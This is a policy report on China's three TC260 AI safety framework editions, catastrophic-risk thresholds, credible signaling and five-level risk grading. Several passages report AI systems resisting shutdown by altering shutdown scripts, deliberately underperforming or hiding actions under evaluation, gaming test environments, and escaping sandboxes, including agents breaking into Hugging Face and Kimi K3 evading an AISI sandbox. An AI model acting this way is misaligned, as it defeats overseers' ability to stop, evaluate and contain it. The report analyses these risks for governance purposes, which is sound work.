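# China's AI safety framework and industry commitments: which catastrophic-risk thresholds Beijing could promote abroad

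## Thresholds, red lines and what a domestic document can signal abroad

Since 2024, Chinese standards bodies, companies and research laboratories have published a series of documents on the worst harms that artificial intelligence might cause. The main ones are a national AI Safety Governance Framework (now in its third edition), a set of voluntary commitments by Chinese companies, and a research framework from Shanghai that sets numerical limits. These documents look similar but differ greatly in how much they commit anyone to. We need terms for those differences to judge which limit on dangerous AI Beijing might press other governments to accept, and whether anyone would find it credible.

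### What a threshold is

A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk that triggers predetermined safeguards or a halt to development or release. Most thresholds now in use come from companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies' policies on severe risks. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, and none of the twelve companies is Chinese.

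The clearest recent example is the *Preparedness Framework* of the American developer OpenAI. A model that reaches the framework's High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A model reaches Critical for cyberattack if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

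On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had met the threshold, the first model to do so. Among other things, Astra had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). One weakness is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided when Astra had met it and decided when the safeguards were good enough, but the process still included a defined condition,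 a finding that the model had met it and a consequence.

Much official writing on AI safety takes forms other than thresholds. A list of risks names harms, such as cyberattacks, but doesn't require any action when a particular model is found to pose them. A risk grade places a system or its use on a scale. TC260, the Chinese committee behind the national framework, uses five grades, from low to extremely serious. A grade becomes a threshold only when someone attaches a duty to it, such as a ban on releasing any system in the top grade. A broad prohibition forbids an outcome, such as AI escaping human control, without specifying what measurement would show that a system was getting close.

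Strictly speaking, a red line is a threshold that no one may ever cross. OpenAI's Critical level is not a red line, because Astra crossed it and still went on the market. Some Chinese documents use the phrase loosely for a broad prohibition, so a reader cannot tell from the words "red line" in a translation whether a limit exists.

One of the two dangers that dominate the debate over catastrophic risk is CBRN misuse, the use of AI to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies usually define their CBRN thresholds by who gets help and how much. In the Anthropic policy that METR excerpted, the lower threshold is significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the higher one is substantial help to the weapons program of a moderately resourced state.

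Loss of control means an AI system acting outside effective human direction in a way people cannot readily stop or reverse. It is harder to turn into a threshold because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might end badly. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* avoids this problem by focusing on the means of control instead of the final harm. Meta asks whether a model could substantially contribute to people losing the ability to evaluate it before deployment or to monitor it in operation. Testers can at least try to measure whether a model can tell that it is being tested and changes its behavior accordingly.

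Any limit also has to account for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. OpenAI could ration access to Astra's cyber abilities because it ran the service, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A threshold for open-weight models therefore has to apply mainly before release.

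### Who does what in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. It guides TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which released the safety framework together with China's computer emergency response center. The industry ministry co-signs the CAC's AI rules and does much of the technical work behind them, partly through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also runs safety benchmarks, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reports. An industry alliance linked to CAICT issued the company commitments. The foreign ministry leads AI diplomacy, according to the Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*

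The people who write limits in China are not the people who negotiate them, so a number in a TC260 document becomes a Chinese negotiating position only when the foreign ministry, or someone above it, takes it up. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds a further difficulty in both Beijing and Washington, where the bodies that know most about testing models often lack authority, and those with authority lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

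### Cheap talk and costly signals

If one government privately assures a rival that it will not attack, the rival learns very little, because a government planning an attack could say the same without losing anything. Scholars of international relations call such statements cheap talk. The rival needs a credible signal, which is a statement or act that would harm the government making it if it were insincere.

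*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can signal their intentions. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word. For example, voters may punish a president who promises on television to defend an ally and then retreats. Fearon called this punishment an audience cost. Leaders sink costs when they take a costly step up front, such as mobilizing troops. In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also carries a greater risk of war. He conceded that real crises do not always follow the model's logic.

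Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) completed the scheme by classifying costs according to whether the sender incurs them now or later and whether they depend on the sender keeping its word. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has matched each of the four resulting kinds to measures in AI policy.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Examples in AI policy |
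|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | No cost at all | Public pledges to test models, votes in multilateral bodies |
| Sunk | Now | None | Licensing rules, test facilities |
| Installment | Later | None | Sustained verification, accounting for AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible | Now | Offsets some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

Quek also ran experiments on how believable people found each kind. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs raised credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs raised it even when they were low. The experiments measured participants' perceptions, not those of foreign ministries, but the results are discouraging for a government that hopes to earn trust with a low-cost document.

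Fearon was writing mainly about threats, whereas a limit on AI is a promise of restraint. Patell and Guest examine how the analysis changes for such promises, using the case of the United States promising not to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. Sunk costs are a weak signal here, because a state with aggressive plans gains even more from being trusted than a peaceful one does. It will accept those costs, wait, and break the promise once it is strong enough. Public pledges are also less credible, since a state that has pulled far ahead may no longer care what others think of it, and its leaders or their aims may have changed by then.

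Their argument also applies to China, but Chinese developers trail the American ones. In May 2026 Jordan Schneider, the host of the podcast ChinaTalk, spoke of a gap of perhaps nine months. A promise to halt at a capability no Chinese model has reached would therefore require little of Beijing today and would bind the leading American developers first. Foreign governments would have good reason to discount it until a Chinese developer reached the limit and stopped.

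Public commitments may constrain Beijing through audience costs, the domestic penalty for backing down. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, which suggest that the Chinese government, like democratic ones, faces disapproval at home when it makes empty threats and commitments. Disapproval alone may not remove a leader from office, though. A leader whose party colleagues can unite against him has more to fear from breaking a promise than one who has made that impossible, and where Xi Jinping falls between the two is debatable. The public must also have heard the promise, and few Chinese citizens read technical standards.

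A domestic document can still become a costly signal if it imposes burdens on Chinese firms that foreigners can observe, or if a leader publicly repeats its limit and stakes his reputation on it. Otherwise it is evidence of attention, which has some value. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 interview, Sheehan noted that misuse and loss of control were more prominent in the 2025 edition of the TC260 framework than in the 2024 one. When he asked people involved what this reflected, they said safety was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

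### Four tests

Four questions separate a limit that Beijing could credibly champion from one that it could not.

1. Does the text contain a limit?
2. Could an outsider check it?
3. Does it cost anyone in China anything?
4. Would other states want it?

A document sets a limit if it attaches a consequence to a condition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives a fair idea of what a regulator expects of the condition. METR reports that companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The last requirement matters because a limit that every existing model has already passed does not restrain any company.

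Western companies also do badly on checking. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, got 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. A vague Chinese text could therefore be no vaguer than its Western counterparts. Rival states need stronger assurance. Patell and Guest note that a rival would need to know both that the models it can see lack the dangerous ability and that no others are hidden from it. The second may require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the other country.

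OpenAI's actions in summer 2026 show what a company may give up to act on a safety threshold. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. After that and the first findings on Astra, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. The figures are the company's own, but a firm indifferent to its threshold would be unlikely to accept such delays and overhead.

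China's known compliance burdens mostly concern matters other than frontier risk. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the law professor Zhang Linghan has explained that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behavior) of frontier models, and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. After issuing its generative AI rules, the CAC held off from new binding law and kept its influence through TC260's updates, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The CAC did finalize binding rules on humanlike AI in April 2026, but they deal with matters such as addiction and the effects on minors. Sheehan's explanation is that Chinese laboratories already have many compliance duties and do not add voluntary testing for frontier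 risks, and he puts such testing far below the American level. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 Seoul summit.

Some jurisdictions already ask AI developers for thresholds. The EU does so in its code, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Biological weapons and cyberattack are among the dangers that Western company policies cover most often, so a Chinese limit on either would address a risk already familiar abroad. It is less clear that Beijing shares the concern. Sheehan suggested, in what he called a half-baked take, that China fears foreign terrorists less than the United States does and so takes CBRN misuse by such groups less seriously. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official for China,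 disagreed. He attributed the relative calm to Chinese assumptions about how little AI adds to existing capabilities, and thought those assumptions might be changing. If Gewirtz is right, evidence of what the models can do could persuade Beijing to take the risk more seriously, though it would have less effect if Sheehan is right.

For a threshold to be exportable, other states must find it acceptable and clear enough to adopt and check. These requirements often conflict. Almost any government could sign a promise that humans will stay in control of AI, because it wouldn't have to change anything. A measured level at which a laboratory must stop work is much harder to sign, as much for Beijing as for any government it might ask.

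## Catastrophic risks in the three editions of the TC260 framework

TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 9, 2024, version 2.0 on September 15, 2025 and version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, each during the government's annual cybersecurity week. Version 1.0 was the first framework of its kind in China. *AI Safety in China #17*, an issue of the newsletter published by the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, noted at the time that the framework gave substantial space to the risks of the most advanced models.

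The CAC guided all three editions but left much of the drafting to specialists. China's computer emergency response center organized the work on 2.0, and the acknowledgments list research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). TC260 organized the work on 3.0. The official notice, published by Xinhua as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support center among the drafters.

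None of the editions is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare 2.0 to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which is also non-binding guidance, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. In its announcement of 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC described the framework as a technical document of the committee. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the newest edition is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. A developer that disregards the framework therefore breaks no law, but it might hesitate to do so because the CAC is also its regulator.

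The word "threshold" occurs once in the relevant sense, in the governance chapter of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The chapter proposes registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold" and giving them safety protection throughout their lives, from design to maintenance. It gives no figure for the threshold, so a developer cannot tell from the text whether its model qualifies, and a foreign government that wanted to copy the rule would first have to choose one.

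The rest of the framework pairs risks with countermeasures. Version 1.0 ends with a table of these pairs, and four of its rows cover the dangers most relevant to this report.

| Risk in version 1.0 | Technical countermeasure that TC260 assigned |
|---|---|
| AI becoming uncontrollable in the future | Emergency controls on AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety |
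| Misuse to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, missiles or cyber weapons | Limits on services, removal of features open to abuse, tracing of end use |
| Use in cyberattacks | Protection of the model against interference and tampering |
| Flaws that spread when developers reuse a foundation model | Protection against tampering, controls on the output of sensitive data |

Some of these pairings make little sense. Protecting a model against tampering helps the company that runs it, but not a hospital or power company attacked with the model's help. Emergency controls inside a ministry would do little against a system that had copied itself elsewhere. Besides these technical measures, TC260 listed broader governance measures such as graded management and traceability, but its 2024 framework clearly identified extreme risks better than it addressed them.

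### Loss of control

The 2024 framework lists loss of control under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. The one-sentence entry describes AI acquiring outside resources on its own, replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. TC260's English text states without qualification that there is a risk of this. The Chinese text seems more guarded. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, describes the 2024 document as saying only that such a future could not be ruled out.

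Version 1.0 also contains an early form of the idea that humans should make the final decision, but it makes users responsible for this. Government departments and operators of critical infrastructure were to keep AI products under human authorization and control, avoid relying entirely on AI for decisions, and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

The 2025 edition added a first step to the scenario, in which AI might undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and only then gather resources, replicate and seek power. It also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to the Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website explained the principle as a guard against risks to human survival and development, and spoke of AI "breaking loose".

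The 2025 edition also added an appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", which opens with loss of control. According to Sheehan and Singer, the appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages of AI systems so that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". The edition suggests countering loss of control with circuit breakers, which cut off a system's operation when something goes wrong, and "one-click control" for use in "extreme situations". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the treatment of extreme risks was one of the edition's most important changes because it brought existential risks into policy considerations.

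The off switch is a concrete consequence, which the 2024 edition lacked, but the extreme situations that call for its use are undefined. One company could use it when a model begins copying itself to other computers, while another could wait for physical damage. An outside inspector could confirm that the switch exists, but not that the company had used it when it should have.

The switch also has to work on a system that may resist being stopped. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box on unexpected autonomous behavior that describes three kinds of incident from industry reports. Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others recognized that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favorable result. Still others exploited flaws in a test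 environment to raise their scores, escaped its isolation and broke into real systems outside. The framework concludes that such behavior calls into question whether AI can be controlled and interrupted, and whether safety evaluations are valid.

The box names no company or model. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits the last kind of incident. In August, according to The Straits Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot had a similar incident when its model Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

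With the box, TC260 now treats loss of control as a present risk as well as a future one. It lists deceiving evaluators, concealing abilities and refusing users' instructions among the safety risks of models, alongside hallucination. The framework also still lists loss of control as a wider danger to society, in the category of derivative risks that the 2025 edition introduced.

The preface raises a longer-term worry that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself as models learn, optimize and recursively improve on their own. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. The preface calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can foresee and control. That is a mild conclusion given the premise. A developer that believed the premise might want to know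 how much of its research it may hand over to AI before somebody has to step in, but the preface gives no figure.

The principles that follow are stronger in tone. The 2024 edition promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 edition adds risks to human survival and development, and calls for holding firmly to a safety "bottom line". It also calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. These provisions amount to a broad prohibition and set no threshold.

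The three behaviors in the box come closer to a usable limit than anything in the principles because testers can check for them. They can order a model to shut down and see whether it does, watch for escape attempts in a sandbox, and compare the model's scores when it does and does not detect signs of a test, though the last is harder. Meta's approach to loss of control rests on the same idea. The box attaches no duty to these observations. If TC260 added one, such as delaying release until the behavior stops, it would have a threshold.

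It is unclear how much weight Beijing gives to the risk of losing control of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged this risk for highly general AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. That ranking seems at odds with the national framework, which lists escapes from test environments as having already happened. The two are compatible if officials think such escapes are a minor engineering problem and a real takeover is still remote. The framework's final-decision rule, at least, has spread beyond it. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines under which users should keep final authority over the autonomous decisions of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

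### Knowledge of weapons and missiles

The 2024 edition already warned that AI could greatly reduce the capabilities non-experts need to design, synthesize, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This list differs from the usual Western one, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), because it omits radiological weapons and adds missiles. The difference matters little for policy within China, but a foreign government that adopted the wording unchanged would get a limit with a different scope from the one in American company policies.

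The reference to non-experts is more promising. The lower of Anthropic's two CBRN thresholds also depends on how much a model helps people with only basic technical training. But TC260 did not say how much help would be too much, or what a developer should do if its model gave that much.

It proposed three countermeasures. Developers should select training data strictly to exclude sensitive data in fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. AI service providers should restrict their services to the intended purpose and remove features that people might abuse. Providers should also improve their tracing of how customers use AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction.

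The 2025 edition expanded the description of the danger, warning of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons. Here "loss of control" means that knowledge escapes the institutions that normally guard it, and the AI system may be doing just what its user asks. It also said that extremist groups and terrorists might acquire such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it composes an answer. As the previous section noted, Sheehan tentatively suggested that China worries less than the United States about terrorists misusing AI. The 2025 edition does not settle the matter, but it shows that the people who draft China's standards considered terrorist misuse.

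The remedy hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. The sentence on excluding weapons data that Sheehan and Singer quote from the 2025 edition is nearly word for word the one from 2024. It no longer fits the danger the drafters describe, because a model that retrieves documents can find dangerous ones that its developer kept out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer also read the 2025 edition as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed admission that modern training inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. If they are right, filtering can reduce a model's knowledge of weapons but cannot remove it all, since chemistry and biology textbooks contain much of what a weapon maker needs to start with.

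Compliance with a rule on training data is also hard to check, because an inspector would have to see the data, which companies guard closely. Testing the finished model for dangerous knowledge is easier, particularly when it is open-weight. A limit on what a model can do would therefore be easier to promote abroad than a rule on training data, but the framework's firmest wording on weapons has been about training data.

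The preface and principles of the 2026 edition emphasize cyberattacks, agents and self-improvement and do not mention weapons of mass destruction. This omission is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because the opening pages of the 2024 edition did not mention these weapons either. Chinese officials were still raising the subject. On September 10, 2026, four days before the release, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and risks from combining AI with biology. Their attention has been uneven, though. According to Concordia AI, China's official white paper on arms control mentioned the convergence of AI with dual-use chemicals but not other ways AI might contribute to CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

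### Cyberattack

The text on cyberattacks has changed most. The 2024 edition mentioned them twice, both times as something people would do with AI. It noted that AI could lower the bar for attackers by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails. It also warned, in the same sentence as nuclear and biological weapons, that people might design cyber weapons able to attack a wide range of targets by discovering vulnerabilities automatically.

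The 2026 edition gives AI-related cyber risks their own heading and lists three. First, attack skills are spreading. An attacker can now launch a complex operation by giving instructions in ordinary language, and might even build and distribute autonomous cyber weapons. Second, defense lags behind. Conventional security relies on fixed rules and samples of known attacks, and it may fail structurally against an opponent that adapts. Third, uneven AI development could upset the balance of cybersecurity capabilities, which reads like the worry of a country whose models trail those of its rival.

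The third danger is that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal breaks the rules, decides on its own to attack, carries out the attack and gets through security boundaries. The framework says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. A second box explains that developers give agents access to networks and files and the ability to run programs, so when sandboxing and monitoring are inadequate, faulty reasoning can turn directly into a real operation. The box adds that in research and testing, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks on their own, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

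This resembles the second half of OpenAI's Critical threshold, but TC260's account specifies no target or degree of success, and it triggers no safeguards. However, a laboratory can run and score a multi-step attack simulation, so the Chinese text at least indicates the kind of evidence a limit would use.

Beijing has its own reasons to want such a limit. The Straits Times reported that on September 13, 2026, the day before the release, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that the strongest American models, among them Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the computer systems on which China's essential services depend. Fear of being attacked gives Beijing a stronger motive than diplomatic courtesy does, and Beijing would obviously prefer that a limit restrain American models first.

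### Open-weight models

The framework writes of "open-source" models, but the dangers it describes apply to any open-weight model.

The 2024 edition treated openness mainly as a solution. To protect China's AI supply chain, it recommended releasing AI technologies under open-source terms and jointly developing chips, frameworks and software. The only related risk it listed was that flaws in a foundation model would pass to systems other developers built on it.

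By 2025 Chinese companies had released many capable open-weight models, and the second edition contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative discussion of their risks. According to the framework, defects could spread and grow as users adapted the models, and open foundation models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, which seems fair, since it would do little about criminals who deliberately retrain a model to help with crimes.

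The 2026 edition states that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of an open model, and that its developer cannot push a fix to every copy. In the same list, TC260 notes that attackers may alter a model's weights directly or plant backdoors in them. Wen added in his interview that the edition calls for stronger safety management of the open-source ecosystem.

The same paragraph also criticizes closed models, on the grounds that their developers design the safety mechanisms alone, the rules are opaque, outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them. The argument has some merit, and events that summer supported it. Hugging Face told reporters that it had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyze the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The balance also protects a commercial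 interest, since many Chinese developers reach users abroad through open release.

The 2026 edition does not conclude that limits on such models have to apply before release. This omission matters because most of the countermeasures TC260 has proposed since 2024 depend on somebody still operating the system. An operator can trip a circuit breaker, trace a customer's end use, limit a feature that attracts criminals, or keep a human in charge of the final decision. Once a stranger runs the model on their own hardware, the developer can do none of these. Of the major countermeasures, only the exclusion of weapons data from training still has an effect after the model is downloaded, and a determined user could train the missing material back in.

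### Who the framework is for

Sheehan and Singer argue that the meaning of these passages depends on their audience. If TC260 wrote mainly for foreign readers, the framework is part of China's AI diplomacy. If it wrote mainly for Chinese readers, the text is much more likely to reflect what officials and experts think, and to preview the standards they will write next.

Sheehan and Singer judged the purpose of the 2025 edition to be more domestic than international. The first edition had led quickly to work on Chinese technical standards, with a draft plan within four months. TC260 launched the second at cybersecurity week, a domestic event, instead of waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a different proposal about spreading AI through other countries' economies. They concluded that the framework lets China lead by example abroad but does not lay the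 groundwork for any specific international agreement.

There is also considerable evidence that the framework is meant for an international audience. The first edition opens with the aims of building consensus among governments and implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's general statement on how the world should govern AI. Its section on international cooperation supports a new institution within the UN framework and proposes studying an AI safety governance alliance that would give developing countries more say. Both early editions came with official English translations. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) presented the second edition to English readers of the state-run Science and Technology Daily. A Chinese expert told China Daily that the second edition aligned China further with international norms such as trustworthy AI.

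Foreign specialists read the framework. The office of the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), which follows Chinese standards for European bodies, reposted TC260's English text of the first edition and then summarized the second in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. But translations and friendly newspaper articles take little effort. They show that Beijing is happy for foreigners to see the framework, but they don't show that it wrote the framework for them.

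The circumstances of the 2026 edition's release support the domestic reading. TC260 launched it at the opening of cybersecurity week in Jinan, a provincial capital, and the expert interview that followed ran on state television and dealt mostly with what regulators and companies should do. Some observers saw a diplomatic purpose in the timing. Concordia AI titled its September 23 newsletter "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". But the date is weak evidence of diplomatic intent, because cybersecurity week falls in September every year and every edition of the framework has come out during it.

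The contents also suit domestic readers. Promoting innovation is still the first priority. The table of contents lists regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out new products under supervision, and separate guidelines for developing, deploying, running and using AI. Appendices cover grading risks and managing agents. Most of this would be of little use to a foreign ministry negotiating about catastrophic risks.

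The general principles in the 2026 edition of TC260's framework call for actively studying consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The 2024 edition has no equivalent. The principle on loss of control mentions building international consensus on governance, and the one on cooperation names WAICO, China's new intergovernmental body, as a platform for reaching a global framework soon. The 2026 list of aims drops the 2024 aim of safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests". Like its predecessors, the 2026 edition includes a full English text.

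Sheehan and Singer's claim that the framework prepares no specific agreement is therefore a little less secure than it was in 2025. The call for consensus guidelines is the closest any edition has come to an opening for one. Still, the verb is "study", and the sentence doesn't specify whether the consensus should be among governments or among Chinese experts. The mention of WAICO can even support the second reading. In 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that the CAC would keep to its regulatory system at home while WAICO represented China abroad. A framework that refers readers to WAICO for international business is consistent with that.

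Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and the framework's principle on loss of control ends with almost the same words. The echo gives Chinese officials a reason to take the passage seriously, and for foreigners it ties a technical committee's text to a public statement by the person whose reputation matters most. As the previous section argued, a leader's repetition of a limit can make it harder to abandon, but only if the phrase is precise enough for someone to notice a breach, and this one is too vague.

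Some of the text would be hard to promote in Washington. The 2026 edition repeats a complaint from 2024 that certain countries use export controls and technological monopolies to maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain. The complaint plainly refers to the United States and is likely to be better received in developing countries. The framework's language on extreme risk, which goes no further than threats to human survival and development, is also milder than what some Chinese speakers have used abroad. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a UN Security Council briefing that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

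The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reported that Beijing had rejected the plan while releasing its own framework. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies had shaped, because it regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty. Beijing can refuse that pause and still want guidelines on catastrophic risk, because it would help write the guidelines, while the pause would keep Chinese companies behind the American leaders.

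## The TC260 five-level risk grading and the standards built on it

TC260 grades AI systems by risk so that developers and inspectors can judge how much care each one needs, which they couldn't do from a list of dangers alone. Its 2024 framework contained only the general idea of grading. The 2025 edition developed that idea into a scheme with three dimensions and five levels, which SESEC ranks among the edition's most significant changes.

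### How a system gets its grade

A grader assesses an AI system on three dimensions. The first is the application scenario, meaning what the system is for and where it operates. A language model's mistakes matter far more when it helps run a power station than when it recommends films. The second is the level of intelligence, which presumably covers both the system's capability and its autonomy. The third is the scale of application, or how widely people use the system. Based on these, the grader assigns one of five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious.

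The names of the top four levels closely follow the scale Chinese officials already use for accidents and emergencies, which runs from general to especially major. These officials will therefore have a rough sense of what a "major" risk is, but a foreign regulator who adopted the five names would need a definition for each.

One principle of the 2026 edition is to grade each risk and match the countermeasures to the grade. Wen Yuheng, the law professor who described the framework as a benchmark for regulators, explained the reasoning in a state television interview, which 华侨网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that the required safeguards go up when a new technology looks riskier and come down when it looks safer. He contrasted this "dynamic balance" with a search for one fixed point between safety and innovation. A threshold is a fixed point of that kind, so if the drafters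 think as Wen does, they may have left one out on purpose.

The 2026 edition changes the grading scheme less than its publicity suggests. According to state television, it puts more emphasis than earlier editions on grading, matching measures to grades, and practicality. The three dimensions are the same as in 2025, but the principles refer to them with the Chinese character 等, roughly "and so on", so a grader could argue for counting openness or cyberattack capability as a separate dimension. Grading still has its own appendix, about three pages long in Chinese, which is now followed by a nine-page framework for managing the risks of agents.

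The 2024 edition's unnumbered registration threshold depended on ability alone, whereas in the grading scheme ability is one consideration among three.

The company that built a system will often be the first to grade its risk. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the 2026 edition, told state television that assessment combines companies' own evaluations, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. This arrangement is sensible if the outside testers are good. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support center, said in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. All three kinds of testing would be relevant to grading a dangerous open model.

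### Grading a model that attacks on its own

Suppose a small laboratory publishes the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help, and only 200 people have downloaded it. Two graders score it on each dimension from 1 (low risk) to 5 (extremely serious risk), then average the scores. The scores and the averaging are invented for illustration.

| Dimension | Grader A | Grader B |
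|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | 2: the laboratory offers it as a coding assistant | 5: anyone can turn it against a hospital or a power grid |
| Level of intelligence | 5: it attacks without help | 5: it attacks without help |
| Scale of application | 1: it has 200 users | 4: one user can attack thousands of systems |
| Average | 2.7, considerable risk | 4.7, extremely serious risk |

The two graders agree on what the model can do, but their grades are two levels apart because Grader A assesses the product as it exists and Grader B assesses what other people could turn it into. Grader B can cite the framework's own warnings that users may remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that attackers may build autonomous cyber weapons.

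They could also disagree about how to combine the scores. If Grader A took the highest score instead of the average, the model would move straight to the top level. Whoever writes an official formula would have to decide whether having few users can offset a dangerous ability, and for cyberattack it's hard to see why it should.

Even the shared score of 5 for intelligence is open to dispute. A grader who understood intelligence as general ability would give a lower score to a model that was excellent at finding software flaws but poor at everything else. A grader who discounted unlikely dangers, as the think tank that played down loss of control did, could also give a low grade to a system whose worst case was catastrophic.

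Better definitions would narrow these gaps, but the grade still wouldn't be a capability threshold, because it can change while the model stays the same. If ten million people downloaded the model, Grader A's score for scale would rise from 1 to 5, raising the average to 4, a major risk. By then the laboratory could not recall the copies. The scheme can also give very different systems the same grade. A homework tutor with 100 million users and no hacking ability might score 3 for scenario, 2 for intelligence and 5 for scale. The average of 3.3 makes it a considerable risk, the same grade Grader A gave the autonomous attacker.

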